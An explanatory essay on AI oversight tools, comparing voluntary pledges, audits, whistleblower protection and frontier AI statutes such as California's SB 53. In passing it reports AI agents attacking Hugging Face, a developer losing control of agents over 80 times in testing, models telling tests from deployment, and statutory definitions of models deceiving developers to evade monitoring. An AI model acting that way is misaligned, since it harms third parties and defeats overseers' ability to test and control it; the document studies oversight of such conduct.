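# How principles, audits, whistleblowing and sanctions work together in AI oversight

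## What are the tools of AI oversight, and what is each for?

AI oversight is how company boards, governments and the public find out what the developers and users of artificial intelligence are doing, judge it, and respond. Its seven main tools are principles, regulation, risk assessments, independent audits, oversight bodies, whistleblower protections and sanctions. These tools developed in different professions, and their terminology is still inconsistent. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 measures from 13 published frameworks and found that common terms such as "risk management" and "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) referred to different activities by different people.

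Sorting the tools by the job they do avoids some confusion. Principles and regulation set expectations. Risk assessments, audits and whistleblowing produce information about whether a company is meeting them. Oversight bodies judge that information, and sanctions impose consequences for falling short. An institution often does more than one job (a regulator may investigate, decide and fine), and a single statute may create several tools.

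### The seven tools

*Principles* are general statements of how people should build or use AI. They include voluntary pledges and carry no legal penalty of their own. On 29 September 2026, the heads of several large technology companies signed such a pledge with President Trump. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the pledge is voluntary but "morally binding", and calls for four layers of protection around the most capable models: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, drily summarised the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

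*Regulation* places binding legal duties on those who build or use AI. The most common example in current debate is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in force since the start of 2026. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. Developers must publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, among other duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws.

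A *risk assessment* is a documented judgement, usually by a system's developer or user, of what harm the system could do and whether the safeguards are enough. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published evaluations under its own Preparedness Framework and rated the model "critical" for cyber risk. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that this is the top level and means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself.

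In an *independent audit*, someone outside a company examines the company or one of its systems against stated criteria. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and counts that review among the first to reach even the lowest.

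*Whistleblower protection* means legal rules that shield insiders from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing or danger. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to adopt policies or contracts that would silence a "covered employee". *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) explains that the term covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state. The protection makes it safer for insiders to share what they already know, but it doesn't produce new information.

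An *oversight body* is a board committee, regulator or public institute that reviews AI activity, with or without the power to stop it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release. Brundage and colleagues note that it and its US counterpart found safety problems, which developers then fixed. Companies also have their own oversight bodies, such as IBM's AI Ethics Board. President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

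A *sanction* is a consequence for a breach, such as a fine, an order to change or withdraw a system, or damages. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an attack that the company's experimental agents launched in July on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state's claims are so far allegations. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* asks for money penalties and for court orders to end what the state describes as a danger to the public.

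### One skipped test

A hypothetical case shows how the tools' jobs connect. A frontier developer has published a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it will assess and manage catastrophic risk. In it, the company commits to testing every new model, before release, for its ability to break into computer networks. The test takes three weeks. When a competitor launches early, managers bring their own release forward and nobody runs the test. The company still describes the model as "evaluated under our framework" in the paperwork released with it.

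| Tool | What it contributes | Where the chain stops without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | A public promise to run the test | Outsiders have no yardstick, and dropping the test is a scheduling decision |
| Regulation | A legal duty to keep the promise | The company has broken its word but perhaps no law |
| Risk assessment | A record with a place for the result, which is blank | No document shows which tests this release needed |
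| Independent audit | A comparison of the promise with the test logs | The company's own description of the release stands unchecked |
| Whistleblower protection | A safe route for the engineer who knows | The engineer weighs a career against a report, and may keep quiet |
| Oversight body | A decision on whether the omission matters and what should follow | The information reaches nobody with a duty to act on it |
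| Sanction | A fine, or an order to test or withdraw the model | The breach is common knowledge, and the next release can go the same way |

Some of these links can substitute for one another. An auditor and an engineer could each reveal the same fact, so oversight can still work without one of them. Losing regulation does more damage than the table suggests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, describes almost exactly this case, in which releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy may be dangerous yet violate no existing law. Many whistleblower protections cover only reports of lawbreaking. Where no statute makes the company's policy binding, the state loses its ground for a fine, and the engineer may lose protection too.

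SB 53 closes part of that gap by requiring the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, committing to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing models without the promised assessments. Nolan and Forlini found no tiers in the documents for any of three releases since May. OpenAI replied that it was confident of its compliance and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project answered that the older framework contains no assessment for loss of control.

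The watchdog needed no inside source because the tiers were supposed to appear in public documents, where anyone could look for them. But if the hypothetical developer published a tier with no test behind it, someone making the same outside check would find nothing wrong.

### Voluntary and binding rules

The White House accord is voluntary and SB 53 is binding, but much of AI oversight falls between the two. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, while most risk management remained voluntary. SB 53 then gave such documents legal force without dictating their content. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the act as an attempt to turn years of corporate commitments into something the public can enforce. The weakness of this design is that a company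 can lower its risk of a breach by promising less.

Breaking a voluntary promise can also expose a company to legal action under laws that aren't specific to AI. California's suit against OpenAI rests on the state's general business and nuisance law. It alleges that the company's assurances about secure testing misled the public and that the company did not follow its own internal policies. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 was of little use against the July attack, which fell outside its terms.

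### Kinds of review

First-party review is a developer's examination of its own work. Second-party review is done by an outsider under contract to the developer, and third-party review by an outsider with no such contract. Bommasani and colleagues use the terms roughly this way, as does *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), but others do not. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which follows older auditing convention, the second party is a customer checking that a supplier has kept to a contract. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) extends "second party" to another team inside the same firm. Some writers also apply "third-party" to a consultant chosen and paid by the company, so the label alone is weak evidence of independence. An independent audit may be second-party or third-party, and it helps to know who pays for it, who sets the questions and who can withhold the answers.

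Auditors who are more independent of a developer tend to have less access to its records. An internal auditor at the invented developer could open the test log right away, but works for the company that moved the release date. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) offers a partial remedy, an internal audit team that is separate from both the builders and the risk managers and reports to the governing body. A contractor can read the log if the contract allows it. A university researcher with an ordinary account has none of these ties, but sees only a working model and can't tell from it that a test was never run.

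Assessments and audits also differ in timing, since assessments usually examine a system's expected use and audits its past use. Chatham House cautions that the terminology is inconsistent, however, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also describes "prospective" audits, run before a release or after a major change. Checking in advance has the advantage that a bad result only causes a delay. But some risks appear only in use, and Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real deployment. Reviews of past use can go out of date because developers keep changing models, filters and connected tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

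Reviewers must also decide whether to examine a system or an organisation. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes "technology-oriented" audits from "process" audits. In the example of the skipped test, an auditor who examines only the company's procedures will find the gap but won't know whether the released model is dangerous. If the auditor examines only the model and it happens to be harmless, the report may be clean even though the company broke its promise.

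Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should mainly assess the company as a whole. They warn of what they call abstraction error, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company but misjudges its overall risk. For example, a company may have a well-guarded public product but also an internal research model with wider permissions and fewer controls, or poor security around its stored models. They found that current reviews pay much more attention to models than to how companies make decisions.

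Examining an organisation takes more work. At the lowest level of assurance described by Brundage and colleagues, an auditor typically spends a few weeks on one system and relies heavily on the company's written statements. At the next level, the work takes months. The auditor interviews staff, reads release checklists and repeats a sample of the company's tests to confirm that they happened as described. An auditor at this level would have a fair chance of catching the skipped test, but Brundage and colleagues still expect auditors to be better at catching mistakes than deliberate deception.

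### Where the tools come from, and why insiders matter

Most of these tools are older than AI. Financial auditing supplied the model of private examiners who read confidential records under rules that public authorities set and enforce. Its catastrophic failures at Enron and Wirecard are the standard warnings, and Brundage and colleagues connect such failures with auditors' dependence on a few large clients. Environmental regulation offers a model of assessment, reassessment and penalties. US agencies evaluate the toxicity of pesticides and reassess it as the science changes, and California fines those who break the rules on using them.

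Whistleblower law originated in statutes against fraud, waste and abuse in government. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts protections in more than fifty other US federal statutes, some of which reach private companies. Securities law added payments for informants. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their tips help secure, and its awards came to about $600 million in 2023, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) takes the financial regulators' programmes as a model for AI.

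In all these fields, the company knows things that outsiders do not. Tobacco firms' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the firms paid for public statements stressing doubt about the harm. Bommasani and colleagues retell this history as a warning about what happens when nobody can check an industry's claims. They do not suggest that AI companies share the tobacco firms' motives.

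AI developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do, even when they act in good faith. They run some of their most capable models only internally, where no outsider can test them. They withhold some safety details because criminals could use them, and others because they are trade secrets. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score for openness about risk mitigations was 31 per cent. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to this imbalance. In its account, companies hold much of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives government the means to verify it.

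The complaint against OpenAI suggests how much a company can keep from outsiders. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI recently admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give detailed information on the full set of incidents. The complaint also suggests a limit on whistleblowing, since insiders can report only what they know. In the invented breach, at least one engineer knows that the test did not happen. By the state's account, OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state alleges that the company had ignored or missed earlier signs. If staff missed them, there was no informed insider for the law to protect, and discovery depended on the company's own monitoring or on the victim.

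## Do principles and voluntary pledges change what companies do?

Companies, governments and professional bodies issued most of the published AI principles after 2016. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) counted the themes in 84 such documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No theme appeared in all 84. Documents that shared a theme differed over what it meant, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice, so counting themes overstates the agreement. A company and its critics may both endorse fairness and still disagree about whether a particular hiring system is fair.

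### Mittelstadt's argument

Mittelstadt (2019) gave a well-known argument for doubting that such documents are enough, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. AI principles had come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt argued that medicine has four supports for its principles that AI development lacks:

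- **Common aims.** Doctors share the goal of the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty. AI developers answer mainly to employers and shareholders.
- **Professional history and norms.** Medicine has long-standing accounts of what a good doctor does. Software development has no close equivalent.
- **Methods for turning principles into practice.** Hospitals have ethics committees, detailed guidance and a stock of worked cases.
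- **Accountability.** Patients can sue for malpractice, and a doctor can lose the licence to practise.

If these supports are what make medical principles effective, similar principles will achieve less in AI. The argument depends heavily on that premise, but Mittelstadt compared the two fields by analogy and didn't measure what principles achieve in either. The conclusion that principles guarantee nothing by themselves is also modest, and someone who finds principles useful can readily accept it.

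The premise about aims still looks sound. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The remark makes most sense if investors' expectations can conflict with safety. Basu noted that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the same time. The premise about accountability has weakened since 2019, now that three US states have frontier AI laws, though AI developers don't need a professional licence that they could lose. The premises about norms and methods are easier to test, since researchers can observe how people respond to a code of ethics and what companies do after making a pledge.

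### Testing a code of ethics on developers

In *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether telling people to consider a code of ethics changes their decisions. The code, from a professional society called the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), is one of the best known in computing. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each ending in an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the code and gave a control group no such instruction. The instruction had no observable effect on the answers.

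The result supports Mittelstadt's view of norms, but the study had limits. The scenarios were hypothetical, so no participant stood to lose a bonus or a job. With 168 people, the study could have missed a small effect. It also tested only a single reminder, so it provides little evidence about whether a code works when an employer builds it into promotions and release decisions.

### Scoring the 2023 White House pledges

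Company pledges are more specific than a professional code, and the Biden administration obtained a prominent set of them in 2023. Seven companies signed in July of that year, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

1. to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous faults;
2. to share information about risks with governments and each other;
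3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run;
4. to reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
6. to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
7. to research risks to society;
8. to apply AI to major social problems.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and had to give a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

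The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13. Scores varied just as widely between promises.

| Promise | Result at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 companies |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Average of 92%, or 84% among the eight companies whose models produce them |
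| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34%; eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | Average of 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
| Share information with government | 2 of 16 companies |
| Help citizens understand AI | None |

(One passage of the paper gives 22.9 per cent for model weights, but the company scores it reports are consistent only with 17.)

A company could score zero and still have kept its word, because the researchers counted only what companies had themselves published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, no company had promised to publish evidence of compliance. A firm with excellent security would have scored zero for model weights if it had published nothing about that security. Withholding some information is sensible, because a detailed description of the defences could help an attacker.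 But each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so Wang and colleagues concluded that others could have disclosed more.

The scores could also be too generous. Companies whose models produce no sound or images got full marks for watermarking without doing anything. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Because the evidence came from the companies, a well-written policy that staff ignored would have counted as a promise kept.

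OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, but its record since then is a reason not to read too much into a high score. One of the five indicators it missed called for evidence that it empowered its trust and safety teams. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that the company had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. One case proves little about the rubric, especially 21 months later, but public documents did not show how the company would treat a warning from its own staff.

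The pledges were vague, which made them harder to score. Companies committed "generally" to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", without saying what would be enough. Wang and colleagues questioned whether such general commitments mean anything, but they showed that outsiders can turn a loose pledge into checkable items. So the methods that Mittelstadt found missing can be built, at least in part, and a government could write pledges in checkable form from the start.

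#### Did the pledge cause the behaviour?

The study has no measurements from before the pledges, so it can't show how much companies changed because of them. The scores suggest that some changed little. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and the researchers suspected that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the rest. The only promise about public reporting that all 16 companies kept was to describe what their models can do, and these descriptions also help advertise the models.

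### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These were easier to check because each company was to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

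Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had documents of this kind, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies did. Companies also faced other pressures in those months, including new European rules, but a pledge that set a date and named a deliverable preceded a visible change in what they published.

The twelve frameworks themselves scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which graded them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. The scores measure the quality of the written plans and not whether companies followed them, so they can't be compared with the 53 per cent average for the White House pledges.

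### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Studies of AI pledges lack a comparison group because nearly all the leading companies signed, but studies of the US chemical industry have one. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the industry's main US trade association started Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no outside verification and no real penalty for members who fell short. Many chemical firms did not belong to the association, so researchers could compare members with non-members.

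In *Industry self-regulation without sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety program. They used federal records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996, and compared each facility's pollution with the level expected for its size and type of business. Members of the program improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because firms can join for the reputation and skip the work.

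In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) confirmed the earlier finding on emissions, estimating that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and attracts wide attention, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract little notice.

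On that reading, a pledge without sanctions works best where it helps companies do what already serves their interests. The near-universal reporting of model capabilities fits this pattern. AI companies have reason to prevent a public disaster that would damage the whole industry. They have less reason to delay a release over a risk that may never materialise or that would fall on strangers.

### The White House accord of 2026

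On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed a pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after a run of incidents in which AI models accessed systems without permission. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. All of the companies except xAI had signed the 2023 pledges, with scores from 50 per cent (Nvidia) to 83 per cent (OpenAI).

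The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with a government task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The White House statement on the dates lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI, which the September reports named. The table combines the four commitments reported in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) with the dates given in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

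| Commitment | What the company undertakes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and stop them entering technical systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
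| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

None of this carries a penalty, and Duball found that the administration had announced no enforcement mechanism. When asked about misuse of the models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would act. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which brings cases against companies for deceiving consumers.

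Wang and colleagues drew three recommendations from the failings of the 2023 pledges, and these are a fair test of the new accord. The first was to be precise. The accord is an improvement here, at least since December, because a company either has an external auditor on 31 December or does not. The other items are looser. The January standards are internal, the board committee need only "aim" to meet, and, as Stan points out, the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The wording also leaves room for argument over who counts as an independent auditor.

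They also wanted commitments tailored to each company's role in the industry, because they had found that some of the 2023 signatories had promised to protect the weights of models they mostly did not build. The 2026 accord applies the same four layers to OpenAI and to Nvidia, which mainly makes chips.

Their remaining recommendation was public verification, for example through a report six months after signing on what each company had done. The accord looks weakest on this point. It states that the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but in webindia123's account the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the layers includes a duty to publish. Outsiders may learn in January that all six companies have hired auditors and still have no way of knowing what those auditors found. Anyone repeating the 2023 scoring exercise would then face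 the same lack of public information.

### The case for pledges

A good argument for principles and pledges is that a short statement of aims is quicker to write than a statute and easier to revise. Six competitors and a president agreed the accord while Congress was at an impasse. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus was "elusive" and that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report from the House's AI task force. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve.

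Pledges also leave room for trial and error. Despite their criticism, Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting the same goal, use one approach across countries with different laws, and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk. This flexibility matters most where nobody yet knows what good practice looks like. A legislature that had required a specific safety test in 2023 might well have chosen one that today's models pass easily or can detect as a test.

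Over time, a pledge can also become a standard that the law holds companies to. Legislators may copy it, as California did when it built on the frameworks that companies had been publishing voluntarily. The accord's text allows for such laws, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A court hearing a negligence claim may treat common industry practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A company that advertises a promise it does not keep may also face a claim for misleading the public, as OpenAI now does in California.

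A voluntary pledge may take the place of the law it was supposed to prepare for. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Three years later there is no such federal law, Trump opposes one, and the government has responded to a serious run of incidents with another pledge. The signatories and their allies disagreed about what the new accord had achieved. Zuckerberg and Amodei each called it a start, while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, in Basu's account, treated the job as done. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a critic of the accord, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

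Pledges have an advantage over executive action because a new president can't simply cancel them. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the 2023 commitments remained in place. By then, however, the government still had no way to check whether companies were keeping them.

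## What do AI safety laws require, and whom do they miss?

Three US states have passed laws requiring companies to publish a frontier AI framework, which companies previously did by choice. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Long passages of the three texts match almost word for word. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the bill she received imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

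### The shared model

The laws work in two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have four main duties:

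1. to write and publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, such as the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards that would follow, and the security of model weights;
2. to follow that framework, and review it at least once a year;
3. to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played;
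4. to report critical safety incidents to the state, and to send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but their transparency reports need to include only basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover biased hiring software or a chatbot that harms one user.

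The statutes list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, alters or steals model weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

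The table compares the statutes, using the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
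| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and yearly audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours from having good reason to believe that one has occurred |
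| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| State's first public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

All the reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. A company that monitors its models poorly will learn of an incident late, and can report it late without breaking the law.

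New York and Illinois also require a large frontier developer to file a statement of who owns it before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and to pay part of the cost of administering the law. California does not require this filing.

### The European Union's approach

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. These include software for decisions about hiring, credit or education, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and make human oversight possible. Companies that use the systems have duties too. A small firm's hiring tool can therefore fall under the EU act but outside all three state laws.

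General-purpose models have separate rules. Their developers must document them, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Whatever its revenue, the developer must then also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

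A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| EU duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | In force since February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
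| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring and credit | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also amended the act to ban apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

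### Letting companies write the standard

The state laws let each company write the safety standard that it must meet. The developer in the earlier example would break SB 53 because it skipped a test that it had promised in its framework. If it had promised only "testing proportionate to the risk", its managers could have argued that a short review was enough. Either wording could satisfy SB 53, which requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum level of safety.

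A company can also change its promises, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. It could therefore relax a commitment, release a model and explain the change afterwards, although its transparency report would still have to summarise the assessments it had made. The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers gives other companies a reason to make vague commitments, since the Midas Project could bring its complaint only because OpenAI had promised something specific.

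The main argument for this design, as for pledges, is speed. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Europe's experience lends this argument some support. The high-risk rules lawmakers adopted in 2024 still don't apply, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to use weren't ready in time.

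Singer and colleagues also argue that legislating early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. "Trust but verify" is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules. A weak first framework then has some value, since it shows legislators which promises companies avoid making. Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step. They want California to build up its capacity for testing and assessment, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Since finishing the work, one of the writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

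Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, focuses more on whose interests the companies' decisions serve. A company that writes its own standard also decides how much risk other people should bear. SB 53 carries penalties, unlike the chemical industry's early Responsible Care programme. California can fine a company for breaking its promises, but has no comparable power over one that promised very little.

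Legislators have considered stricter laws. Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). No company can avoid such a ban by careful drafting. The final act does not include one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that it also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

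California's SB 53 gives the state few ways to verify what companies report. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries, but the act gives it no power to inspect a model or demand the test logs. Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, and must first learn that something is wrong. New York and Illinois go further. New York requires frameworks to describe the company's practices "in detail", and its new office can write rules and add reporting requirements. These measures are suited to exposing vague promises. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit, which is better suited to finding out whether companies have broken their promises.

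There is little public evidence yet on how well these laws work. California's first summary of incidents is due from January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders may therefore learn how many incidents companies reported but be unable to judge whether any were left out.

### Companies below the thresholds

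The revenue threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company with billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue falls into the lower tier, however capable its model is. It doesn't need a framework. It must report critical safety incidents, but in all three statutes only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to report.

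The laws' main duties don't apply to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even if better training methods have made it as capable as one above that threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify which companies the law covers, which is difficult today because they usually have to estimate how much computation a developer used. The department cannot change the thresholds itself, because that would take a new law.

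### Models used only inside the company

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the statutes define as making the model available to a third party. A company that uses a model only for its own research or programming can do so for months without publishing a report. The company's framework must cover the risks of internal use, but the public cannot see how the company applied that framework to a particular model.

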